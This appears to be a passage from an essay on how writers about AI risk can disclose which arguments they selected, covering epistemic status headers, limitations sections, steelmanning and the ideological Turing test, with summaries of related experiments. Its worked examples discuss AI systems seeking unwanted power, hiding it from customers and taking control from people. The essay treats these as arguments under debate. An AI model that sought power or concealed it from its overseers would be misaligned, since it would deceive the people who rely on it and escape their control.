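One commenter objected that time is a poor measure of quality, since five minutes of thought about economics by the economist Robin Hanson is probably worth more than five hours by an average undergraduate. Raemon replied that readers can allow for who is speaking, and that under the existing custom both would write "pretty confident". Another commenter thought the scale confused hard thinking with testing, because a person can put great effort into pure speculation, and would have preferred authors to say how easily someone could prove them wrong, from "trivial" to "never". Raemon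 answered that the easy steps were there to get people started and that the scale was meant to move quickly to empirical tests. Raemon edited the post to make this clearer. Raemon also foresaw token efforts, such as trying something on a couple of people and calling it a randomised trial.

Effort alone does little to reassure readers about selection. Someone who spends forty hours collecting reasons for alarm has more to choose from, like the senders with fifty balls in Farina and colleagues' experiment. Of Raemon's steps, the deliberate search for flaws is the most useful for this purpose, provided the author reports the results.

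### Reasoning transparency

Headers are too short to hold everything readers need. *Reasoning Transparency* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the question a reader brings to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, the reader needs to know, for example, whether the author has presented the evidence fairly, what shortcuts the author took and what could change the author's mind.

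Muehlhauser makes three main recommendations:

- Open with a summary of the key takeaways, linked to the sections that support them.
- Indicate throughout which considerations matter most to those takeaways.
- Indicate throughout how confident you are in the major claims and what support you have for them.

Support for a claim can be anything from a careful examination of studies to "a vague impression", as long as the author says which it is. Where possible, authors should also provide quotations with page numbers, data and code, archived copies of sources, and transcripts or summaries of conversations. Muehlhauser's extreme example is the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation. The review has 125 endnotes and a list of open questions, and he thinks most analysts should not go to that much trouble.

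None of the recommendations is to list what the author left out, even though the first of the reader's questions is about fair presentation. Some of the model passages come close, however. One reviewer reports spending less than an hour, looking only at systematic reviews from one respected organisation and then running a few searches for articles that challenged them. This tells a reader that there was a brief search for contrary evidence. A report on forecasts of advanced AI says that its author did no literature search, because they had followed the small field since 2011 and felt they knew where the best work was. A reader can tell that the report covers what one well-informed person already knew about, which could easily leave out a critic from another field.

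In a report on treatments for insomnia, Muehlhauser estimates how many systematic reviews he missed. He found about 70 and was 70 per cent confident that he had missed fewer than five of a defined type. Arguments about AI are harder to count than systematic reviews, but an author could make a similar guess about how many published critics they had not read. Muehlhauser's report on consciousness also describes his starting views, which the 84 per cent example leaves out. He says he already held his four key assumptions before he began, came away more convinced, and cannot rule out that this was confirmation bias.

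A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay argued that this style suits narrow analytical questions better than worldviews. On a question such as whether capitalism is the right framework for society, the commenter thought it may miss the larger picture. Another commenter asked whether readers of a claim about capitalism would rather not know if it came from prize-winning research, a survey of 100 people or personal experience. The second commenter seems right that writers should state the support for a claim, but splitting a worldview into separately rated claims can lose the connections between them.

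### A vague header rewritten

Suppose someone has written an essay arguing that advanced AI could take control from people, and puts this at the top:

> Epistemic status: fairly confident, though this is a complicated subject and I could be wrong.

Here is a version that follows the advice above and adds the missing information about selection:

> Epistemic status: I think there is about a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will permanently take control from people this century. I base this on three claims. AI will outperform people at nearly all work (85 per cent). If it does, some widely used system will seek power that its developers did not want it to have (60 per cent). If that happens, people will fail to stop it (20 per cent). Most of the essay is about the second claim, which I believed before I started. I spent four days reading six writers who accept it and five who reject it, and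 I asked two of the five what I had missed. I ended up with eleven considerations for the claim and nine against. The essay includes six for and two against. I cut three objections from economics because I did not feel able to judge them, and the rest for length. The full list is at the end, with the two critics' replies.

A reader learns from the first header only that the author leans towards the conclusion. "Fairly confident" could describe the 85 per cent or the 60 per cent, and a reader might easily apply it to the loss of human control, which the author thinks has a 10 per cent chance.

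The second header lets the reader correct for selection. The essay gives six points for the second claim and two against, but the full list has eleven for and nine against, which is close to even. If a reader starts at even odds on the claim and each consideration counts as it did in the earlier example, taking the essay's eight points at face value leads to 84 per cent. Using the full list leads to 69 per cent. The correction is rough, because the twenty considerations will overlap and differ in weight, but it is in the right direction.

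The reader can also see which estimates to check. The author's 60 per cent may not fully reflect the three economic objections. The third claim lowers the chance that all the claims are true from 51 per cent to 10, so the result depends heavily on whether people could stop such a system, which the essay barely discusses. A reader who gave that claim 60 per cent instead of 20, and agreed with the author on the rest, would get about 31 per cent overall.

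A one-sided writer could imitate this header too, but not in a minute. They would need nine objections that a critic would recognise as real ones, and replies from two critics who could complain if the writer had misquoted them. The candid writer pays as well. The new header is about ten times as long as the old one, and one LessWrong user pointed out that a header takes up the preview text that might persuade people to read the post at all. (This user had taken to putting such notes after the first paragraph.)

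### Objections to headers

Some headers are jokes, such as "Divine revelation", one of the EA Forum explainer's examples. Quanticle had a friend who kept a blog devoted to mock statuses. Quanticle also ignored most real ones, seeing them as an extra field where authors could show how witty and subversive they were. Raemon agreed that witty headers were becoming more common and hoped that the proposed menu, with optional free text, would discourage them.

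One user disliked the menu because every option was slightly wrong. Quanticle replied that fixed labels lose some of the writer's nuance but help the reader compare and filter posts. Another user thought that even "Casual" was informative, since a more confident author would probably have said so. A critic answered that readers can guess such connotations only if they share the writer's culture. Rice describes the same trade-off between standard labels and precision. Free text is better for disclosing selection, because no menu option lets an author say which arguments they dropped.

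Serious headers can be status displays too. A long comment on Muehlhauser's essay includes two sample headers for the comment itself. The first mentions several hours of thought, more than a decade of judging arguments online and a year of training in logic. The second mentions tiredness, a few minutes' thought and a lack of expertise. The commenter argued that the first would impress some readers as knowledgeable, that the second would impress others as honest and humble, and that neither has any bearing on whether the argument is right. The last claim goes too far, because expertise and care do make an author somewhat more likely to be right. But the example shows that authors also select what goes into the header.

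Another complaint is that headers license people to publish half-finished work. Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, admits to having started using them for this reason and finds it hilarious that readers praised the habit. Zuegel had written an essay claiming that totalitarian government might make sense on a very small scale, as in Singapore, but left it in a folder for years because of doubts about the conclusion. A conversation with a friend then made Zuegel realise that an author could simply state the doubts. Zuegel argues that headers let people explore odd ideas without staking their identity on them, and help readers find the exact step they disagree with. Rice similarly argues that rough posts sometimes contain valuable insights that would otherwise go unpublished.

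The defence is reasonable, but the Singapore essay also shows what a plain confidence label can leave out. Zuegel recalls being able to make just as many good arguments in the opposite direction. A reader who knew this would give the published arguments very little net weight. A reader who saw only "low confidence" couldn't infer it, because the label could also mean that the author had found a few weak arguments and stopped.

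A single rating is also a poor fit for an argument with many parts, as the invented essay shows. The EA Forum explainer recommends separate notes for different sections of a long post that makes several claims. Muehlhauser puts a confidence level next to each major claim.

Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on Raemon's proposal, suggested that the header may be unnecessary because a better writer would deal with these things in the body of the text. Raemon replied with the example of a blogger who had written a post in a more confident tone than she felt, because she found it harder to think while checking every sentence for modesty. A header lets such an author write plainly and state the doubt once, but this works only if readers remember the header as they read. The explainer warns that they may not, and advises very uncertain authors to repeat the uncertainty in the body. The journalist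 Ezra Klein also worries that a modest header above an aggressive argument may make the author more believable. It is safest to use the header for facts about the whole text, such as how the author searched and what they left out, and to put doubts about a particular claim beside that claim.

### An experiment with quality labels

The nearest experiments come from public health. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, ran two randomised online trials with American adults, using quotas to match the population on age and gender. Participants saw a graphic showing a 16 per cent chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission without eye protection and a 5.5 per cent chance with it. The researchers varied what they told participants in the graphic about the quality of the evidence, then asked them to rate the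 information and the intervention on scales from 1 to 7.

The first trial had 949 participants and compared "low" with "high" labels. Participants who saw "low" trusted the information less (4.11 against 4.74), thought eye protection less effective (4.16 against 4.64) and were less inclined to wear it (3.47 against 3.85). These differences were small, at 0.39, 0.27 and 0.18 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Labels that said "quality" of evidence and labels that said "certainty" of evidence produced no detectable difference in these ratings.

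The second trial had 1,191 participants and added a version of the graphic without any label.

| Label on the evidence | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

Compared with no label, a "low" label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19. A "high" label made no statistically significant difference to either, and this time intentions did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people who saw no label responded as if the evidence were high quality. They also suggest that people may instead assume middling quality by default and react more strongly to bad news than to good. The averages are consistent with this second explanation,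 since the unlabelled group was about two thirds of the way from the "low" group to the "high" group on both trust and effectiveness.

Participants did not treat a missing label as a warning. If readers of AI risk essays behave similarly, they will give speculation more credit when it is unlabelled than when it is labelled speculative, so an author with a weak essay gains by leaving the header off. An author who writes "high confidence" may gain very little from it.

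That comparison needs care because the labels in the trials were ratings with no explanation and concerned a single health measure. They were also modelled on GRADE, in which assessors rate a whole body of studies by published criteria. An essayist who writes "speculative" is rating their own work on a private scale and has an interest in how readers respond. The rating may also cover only the arguments the essayist chose to include, whereas a GRADE assessor is supposed to consider all the relevant studies.

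An author's label may also change readers' opinion of the author. Schneider and colleagues asked people how trustworthy, accurate and reliable the information was, and people trusted it less when they saw the label "low quality". An essayist who admits that the evidence is weak might make readers trust the essay less but the essayist more, and these trials cannot show which effect would be larger.

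## Do "considerations against" sections change what readers conclude?

A "considerations against" section can lower readers' confidence in a conclusion, leave it unchanged or even raise it. The effect depends partly on what the author does after stating an objection. Many authors rebut each objection, and some leave objections unanswered. A few say how much an objection changed their own estimate, which gives readers the most information.

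### One objection written three ways

Suppose an author argues that AI systems will seek power their developers did not want them to have, and knows of a reasonable objection about commercial incentives. The author can rebut it:

> AI systems will probably seek power. Some people say companies will fix any system that does, because customers won't pay for software that disobeys them. But customers can complain only about what they notice, and a system that wanted power would have reason to hide it.

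The author can leave it standing:

> Companies have a strong reason to fix any system that seeks power, because customers won't pay for software that disobeys them. I don't have a good answer to this, but I still think AI systems will probably seek power.

Or the author can weigh it:

> Companies have a strong reason to fix any system that seeks power, because customers won't pay for software that disobeys them. But customers can complain only about what they notice, so I am not fully reassured. This objection lowers my estimate of the chance that AI systems will seek power from 75 per cent to 60 per cent.

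The same honest author, 60 per cent confident, could have written all three.

The rebuttal may well be sound, and it helps readers who had the same worry. But it is one more argument that the author selected to support their conclusion. If the essay rebuts four objections, the reader may suppose that any others would fail too. The case then looks stronger, although the reader has learned nothing about what the author left out. The passage also doesn't show whether the author finds the rebuttal convincing, because the same passage could come from someone who thought the objection worthless or someone who lost a good deal of confidence over it.

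An unanswered objection gives the reader a reason for doubt. It is weaker evidence of the writer's honesty, since in Dziuda's model persuaders also include some contrary arguments to look honest. The reader also has to guess how much the objection matters. "Probably" could mean 55 per cent or 95, and an author might leave an objection unanswered because it is devastating or because it seems too minor to address.

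When an author says that an objection lowers their estimate from 75 to 60 per cent, readers can work out how much weight the author gives it. The odds fall from 3:1 to 3:2, so the author thinks the objection halves them. A reader who started at 30 per cent, had not thought of the objection and trusts the author's judgement of it can halve their own odds to reach about 18 per cent. A reader who thinks the objection should cut the odds to a fifth can apply that to the author's 3:1 and see that the rest of the author's case would then support a probability of about 38 per cent. An author who dislikes numbers can do something similar in words, for instance by writing that an objection would delay the danger without removing it.

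Stated weights have weaknesses too. A one-sided writer who wants readers to end at 60 per cent can claim to have started at 90 to appear to have conceded a lot. Readers can check whether the rest of the essay supports 90, though few will. Objections also overlap, so an author who lists several should give their combined effect. And the weights cover only the objections listed, unless the author adds something like "the other objections I know of would together lower my estimate by less than five points".

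### A trial of limitations sections

The closest experiment comes from medicine and concerns objections that are stated but not answered. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) took the abstracts of 30 systematic reviews that had all favoured a treatment. They made two versions of each, one without any limitations and one with a limitations section of at most two sentences just before the conclusion. Nine of the original abstracts already mentioned limitations, which the researchers deleted from one version and rewrote for the other. They also hid the names of the treatments, authors and journals.

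One of the abstracts compared two drug treatments for advanced cancer of the urinary tract. The added section mentions small samples and poor methods, and reports that no study was blinded or placebo-controlled and that two closed early. Both versions of the abstract have the same conclusion, which states that one treatment "significantly increases" the likelihood of a response.

The researchers invited 4,807 corresponding authors of clinical trials to take part and enrolled 300, all of them clinicians. Each read one abstract, which included a limitations section for half of the participants. The participants knew the study was about how people interpret abstracts but not that it was testing limitations sections.

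On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the results was 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the section's effect ran from a 0.7-point decrease to a 0.4-point increase. Confidence in the conclusion's validity was 4.0 with the section and 4.1 without it. Belief that the treatment could benefit patients was 4.3 with the section and 4.4 without it, and the likely influence on participants' own practice was 3.8 in both groups. Participants rated the review's rigour slightly higher with the section (4.4 against 4.1). None of these differences was statistically significant.

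Yavchitz and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall of one point. The result makes a fall that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. In Schneider and colleagues' second trial, the "low" label had an effect on trust equivalent to about 0.6 points on the scale used here, and an effect of that size is inside the interval.

### Why the caveats had so little effect

Yavchitz and colleagues suggest that the readers may have already allowed for the limitations. About half had co-written a systematic review, and three quarters had more than ten years of clinical experience. Even without a limitations section, they rated their confidence in the results below 5 out of 10. If they had already allowed for the limitations, they were right not to lower their confidence further, because a reader should not count the same objection twice. Newcomers to the AI debate don't know the usual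 objections, and might respond more to a section that lists them. Yavchitz and colleagues call for trials with less expert readers.

The added sections were also short, half of them 27 words or fewer, and often generic. In 22 of the 30 abstracts they mentioned a risk of bias in the underlying studies, and in 15 they mentioned publication bias, the tendency of favourable results to get published more often. A caveat that would fit most reviews, good or bad, is very weak evidence of a review's quality. An essay on AI risk that warns that "the future is hard to predict" has the same problem. But the cancer abstract's limitations were quite specific, so vagueness is at best part of the explanation.

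A third possibility is that the unchanged conclusion influenced readers more than the caveat did. Readers of the cancer abstract learned that the studies were small and unblinded, and then that the treatment "significantly increases" responses, but they had to work out for themselves how the first point affected the second. The limitations section didn't answer the objections, and it gave readers no sign that they had changed the author's estimate.

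Finally, the averages could hide opposite reactions. A doctor who expected serious flaws and read about mild ones should become more confident, while one who expected none should become less confident. The trial showed no sign of this, since ratings were no more spread out with the section than without it, but it wasn't designed to test for such differences.

### Changing the conclusion instead

If the unchanged conclusion was the problem, rewording it should have a larger effect. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), including three researchers who also worked on the limitations trial, tested something close to this in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They defined spin as reporting meant to convince readers that a treatment is more beneficial than the results show. They collected abstracts of published cancer trials that had not found a statistically significant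 effect on their main outcome but whose conclusions contained spin. Then they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original abstract or a version rewritten without the spin.

The table compares the two trials. The group averages for the second trial come from The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 10.

| | Limitations section added | Spin removed |
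|---|---|---|
| Source | Yavchitz and colleagues | Boutron and colleagues |
| Original conclusion | Favours the treatment | Makes a non-significant result look favourable |
| Benefit to patients, before and after the change | 4.4 and 4.3 | 3.6 and 2.9 |
| Fall in rated benefit (95% interval) | 0.1 (-0.4 to 0.7) | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| Rigour of the research, before and after the change | 4.1 and 4.4 | 4.5 and 5.1 |

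Removing spin lowered the rated benefit by 0.71 points in one trial, while adding limitations lowered it by about 0.1 in another. This is weak evidence that rewording conclusions works better than adding caveats, because the two intervals overlap a good deal and chance could account for the gap. The trials also used different texts, with favourable reviews in one and single studies with disappointing results in the other.

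The rewriting may also have done more than tone down a conclusion. According to The ASCO Post, the spin included incomplete reporting of the main outcome and selective reporting of statistically significant secondary ones. Removing such spin gives readers results they would not otherwise have seen, which helps correct for selection. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to versions of the same text with a caveat, a reworded conclusion, both or neither.

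The clinicians who read the original abstracts apparently noticed a problem, because they rated those trials as less rigorous, but they still thought better of the treatments. They were also more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3), which might have revealed the problem, but a busy reader may never read it. Participants in Brenner and colleagues' juror study and Enke's number-guessing study similarly knew that something was missing but failed to correct for it.

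If this carries over to AI risk, an author who takes an objection seriously should word the conclusion to reflect it. If an essay concedes that commercial incentives could prevent power-seeking but ends with "AI systems will seek power", many readers will take away the ending. Concluding that "AI systems are somewhat more likely than not to seek power" would account for the objection and show how much weight the author gave it.

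### What rebuttals do for persuasion

Communication researchers have often compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also mention opposing arguments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of these comparisons. Two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages (equivalent to a correlation of 0.08, across 42 studies), while those that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive (-0.05, across 65 studies). *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found the same ranking. The differences are small, since a correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54 people in 100 and persuading 46. The effects also vary between studies. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much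 Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled both kinds of two-sided message across 107 studies and 20,111 participants. The average effect was almost exactly zero, and a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from -0.28 to 0.27.

These studies measured persuasion, so they cannot show whether readers of either kind of message ended up closer to the truth. They do suggest why essays contain so many rebuttals. A writer who raises objections and answers them is slightly more persuasive than one who ignores them, while a writer who raises them without answering is slightly less persuasive. Unanswered objections are often more useful to a reader trying to correct for selection, but they reduce persuasion so little that a one-sided writer could easily include a few to appear balanced.

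O'Keefe welcomes the results because they suggest that good argument and effective persuasion go together. In the theory of argument O'Keefe uses, people who make a claim have a duty to defend it, and mentioning an objection without answering it looks like evasion. That complaint is fair if an author is withholding a good answer. But the duty also encourages authors who have no good answer to give a bad one, when readers would learn more from an admission that the objection still stands.

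### Where two opposing texts put their objections

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, would kill everyone. They answer some objections in the book and others on a website with a page for each chapter. In *Resources for Introduction*, they explain that they wrote the book to cover "the entire core argument", and they invite readers to look online for objections that it "couldn't do justice to".

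The book answers several of the objections newcomers are most likely to raise. *Resources for Chapter 1* says that chapter covers whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, and *Resources for Chapter 6* says that chapter explains how an AI "stuck inside a computer" could threaten people. Other objections are addressed online. *Resources for Chapter 5* promises to "summarize and respond to" a long list of "hopes and copes" about how superintelligence might benefit humanity. *Resources for Chapter 11* introduces ideas for making AI safe and "proposed reasons for optimism".

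Nearly all of this is rebuttal, though it discloses more than most rebuttals do because it says where the objections came from. *Are you just pessimistic?* explains that people keep asking the authors the same questions and that it is useful to have the responses in one place. Readers can submit questions that the site has missed. A list of what people actually ask is harder to rig than a list of the author's favourites, but it can still omit a strong technical objection that few people know about, and the authors decide which submissions to answer.

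The same page contains an argument against weighing up stories on each side. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. An imaginative person could fill a book with stories of how this happened, and someone else could fill another with stories in which it didn't. Nobody should conclude that the truth is somewhere in the middle, because the prediction is so specific and nothing is steering the world towards it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of a superintelligence that turns out well for people, so they see each hopeful story as one narrow possibility among many that end differently.

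They are right that the number of stories on each side is almost worthless as evidence, since anyone can invent more. But a critic might also dispute the claim that good outcomes are a narrow target, for example by arguing that developers choose training methods precisely to steer systems towards such outcomes. The authors believe current methods give people very little ability to choose where an AI steers. One good objection of that kind would matter more than a hundred hopeful stories, and readers would benefit from knowing how much it changed the authors' views. A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

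A note on the page comes closer to weighing objections. The authors write that even if a reader can say only that the odds of superintelligence killing everyone are "maybe" fifty-fifty, that is still far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Readers can learn from this that only very strong doubts would change the authors' policy advice, but not how much any particular objection lowered the authors' own estimate.

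Narayanan and Kapoor dealt with objections very differently in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They state in the essay itself that they will not answer counterarguments point by point. They argue against the rival view of AI as impending superintelligence where it bears on their own case, but they don't collect objections in a list. They also say that they cannot be certain and are describing what they see as the median outcome, without trying to quantify probabilities. Readers therefore know that counterarguments exist, but have no probability estimate that an objection could have lowered.

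Readers who want the objections in one place have to turn to a critic. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) but again declined to answer point by point. They thought Alexander had mostly talked past them and that they would probably do the same in return, and they offered moderated conversations instead.

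The guide does take up one of Alexander's main objections, that AI systems might rapidly improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their essay should have been more explicit about this, but answer that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems' technical design. They also think researchers are nowhere close to self-improvement, but they don't rest their conclusion on that. They thus rebut the objection and also show that they give it almost no weight. A reader who disagrees about how soon self-improvement will arrive can see that this alone would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, and can concentrate on whether the outside obstacles would hold.

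Narayanan and Kapoor also admit, more broadly, that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" and not just slightly, because they regard their view and the superintelligence view as coherent packages. On their account, a reader who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the framework is mistaken should keep a 70 per cent chance that its predictions are roughly right and a 30 per cent chance of a very different future, rather than just make each prediction a little less optimistic.

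## Does stating the opposing view at its strongest help the reader?

A strong statement of the opposing view can give readers arguments that a one-sided essay would leave out. But readers can't reliably judge from it how fairly the author chose those arguments, unless people who hold the view have checked it.

### Four standards for describing an opponent

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing view that a writer can construct. Its opposite is a straw man, a weakened version that is easy to refute. Under the principle of charity, an older idea from philosophy, readers choose the most reasonable interpretation when someone's words could mean several things. A writer who steelmans can also add arguments the opponent never made.

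The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends what he calls Rapoport's rules, after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. In Dennett's *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, the critic's first step is to restate the target's position clearly. In the written version on Farnam Street, the critic should put the position so well that the target wants to thank them. The critic should then list points of agreement, mention anything learned from the target, and only after that start to criticise. Younis (2026) writes in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that Dennett worded the rules himself, from memory of his correspondence with Rapoport, and that the first rule requires only a fair and clear restatement, not a stronger one.

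The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011). In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, while in Caplan's, a person tries to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan offered a bet in which he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

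For a reader, the main difference between these methods is who judges whether the writer has represented the opposing view well. With steelmanning and charity, writers judge themselves. Under Rapoport's first rule, the person whose view is being described is the judge, and in the ideological Turing test, the judges are other people who hold that view.

### What a steelman can and cannot show

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that writers almost never follow the first rule, but that following it saves a lot of time for readers trying to form a quick impression of a debate. Newcomers to AI risk are such readers, and a good steelman gives them some of the arguments they are missing. Writing one also tests the author, who will struggle to do it if they think the other side has no serious reasons.

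Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call improving an opponent's argument "iron manning". They accept that people learn most from arguing with a robust opponent, and that a writer who can't find one should build one. But they also show how iron manning can mislead. The Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates had fallen over Reagan's time in office, a much easier claim to support. This made the interviewer look wrong, although she had been right about the claim Cantor actually made.

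Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. A writer interested in technical progress might try to strengthen their view by turning it into a claim that AI models will soon stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject that reading. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they warn that people who came round to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 may not have understood it. If the writer refuted this version by pointing to rapid progress, readers would think Narayanan and Kapoor's argument had been refuted in its strongest form, even though the writer hadn't addressed it.

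The author also chooses which opposing view to strengthen. Some critics think AI is mostly hype, while others think it is powerful but controllable, and a steelman of one view leaves out the other. When a steelman is weak, readers can't tell whether the view itself is weak, the author doesn't know it well, or the author didn't try very hard. A steelman therefore discloses the best opposing argument the author was able and willing to build, which may be much weaker than the best one available.

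### Bensinger's objection and Davis's reply

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger argues that steelmanning is a skill worth using occasionally, but that people who disagree should mostly try to learn about the subject, pass each other's ideological Turing tests and find their cruxes. Replacing somebody's belief with a better one misstates what they believe and makes mistakes harder to notice and learn from. Bensinger likes the word "charity" even less, because some people use it for working out what a person means, some for steelmanning and some for a mixture of the two.

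He quotes two people who have been on the receiving end. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, found that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Yudkowsky warned that a steelman usually ends up weaker than the original. (Bensinger wants people to get the substance of a view right and doesn't care whether they can imitate its holders' jargon.)

The best reply is Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Zack M. Davis usually wants to learn about the world and is interested in other people's beliefs mainly as a means to that. Davis could not pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think it would be worth the time to learn how. Nor does Davis want critics to have to pass an ideological Turing test (ITT) before they speak, since fewer would then point out errors. If a criticism is flawed but a repaired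 version exposes a real weakness, Davis wants to hear the repaired version. Programmers do this all the time when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes. Davis concedes that some people who believe they are improving an argument make it worse, and calls the ITT a "crucial remedy" in such cases.

Davis's view holds for someone trying to work out whether AI is dangerous, because a repaired objection can be sound even if nobody holds it. But readers of a persuasive essay can't see whether the author repaired the objection or damaged it. An author can help by stating the critics' argument in a form the critics accept, and then adding, "A stronger argument, which they don't make, is this." Readers then get the stronger argument without mistaking it for the critics' view.

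### Can people pass the test?

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of British disputes about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each participant wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. The researchers put all the reasons into the first person and cut insults. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing which side had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated view agreed with it at least as much as with the average genuine reason, rounded to the nearest point.

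| View | Holders' agreement with genuine reasons | Holders' agreement with imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

The imitations were fairly good overall, but worst on vaccines. The first row shows why such a test needs genuine statements for comparison. Non-vegans were lukewarm about the reasons vegans wrote when imitating them, but just as lukewarm about the reasons other non-vegans wrote. When Brand and colleagues instead counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell from 71 to 32 per cent. Participants who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more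 likely to pass.

Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024), in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, asked 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words on why they supported a party. Half wrote as if they belonged to the other party, and writers earned a bonus if they convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. They did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. A statistical model got about 70 per cent right, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that people missed.

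Writers' predictions of how convincing their own statements would be did not correlate with how convincing they turned out to be, which is a reason not to rely on authors who vouch for their own fairness. The findings also complicate Caplan's suggestion that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. When both sides can do this, as Democrats and Republicans apparently can, his reasoning counts against both positions.

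People may do worse on less familiar arguments. In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, and Mastroianni and colleagues report that the partisans were not good at it. Americans constantly hear about the two parties, but few people hear much about the reasoning of particular AI researchers, so AI risk may be more like health care than party politics.

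### How to test an essay on AI risk

Suppose an essay argues that AI will take control from people, and includes a 300-word account of the view that companies can control advanced AI without first aligning it with human aims. The test could work as follows:

1. An organiser other than the author recruits people who hold that view and have not read the essay. They should have similar expertise to the author, since Caplan advises comparing intellectuals with intellectuals in the same field.
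2. Six of them each write 300 words explaining the view and answering the essay's main argument. The author's account has to cover the same ground.
3. The organiser removes names and insults and mixes the author's account with the other six.
4. Thirty more people who hold the view read all seven in random order. For each, they say whether they think a real supporter wrote it, how far they agree with it and what important reasons it leaves out.
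5. The organiser compares the scores. If the judges accept the genuine accounts 70 per cent of the time and the author's 65 per cent of the time, the author has done about as well as a real supporter. A score of 30 per cent would be a clear failure.
6. The author publishes the scores, all seven accounts and the list of missing reasons with the essay, and reports any earlier attempts.

The judges must not know whose account they are reading. The libertarian Ilya Somin once tried to pass as a liberal in front of blog readers. He reports in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more of them thought he had failed than succeeded, partly because they already knew who he was.

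The question about missing reasons matters most for detecting selection. An author could describe three of the critics' weaker reasons perfectly and leave out the best one, and judges who rated only the reasons included might approve. Aikin and Casey use the term "weak man" for refuting an opponent's weakest argument as if that settled the matter.

Thirty judges are enough to catch a caricature but not a subtle slant, because a score of 65 per cent would have a margin of error of about 17 points. It is also important to report earlier attempts, because if a poor account has a one in five chance of passing by luck, an author who secretly tries five times has about a two in three chance of passing at least once.

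If an author passes the test, readers know that supporters of the view accept the author's account of it, and outsiders can check this in the published results. A skilled persuader could also pass, but only by printing a version of the opposing case that its supporters recognise. The test covers only the view the author chose to describe, and it doesn't show how the author selected the arguments for their own side.

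### Effects on readers and writers

Younis ran three preregistered experiments in which participants read exchanges between two speakers about charitable giving. In each exchange, one speaker restated the other's position accurately, misrepresented it, or didn't restate it. Misrepresentation made the speaker seem less trustworthy and less reasonable. But these participants saw the original position alongside the distortion. Readers of an essay on AI risk often see only the author's version, so they may not notice the distortion.

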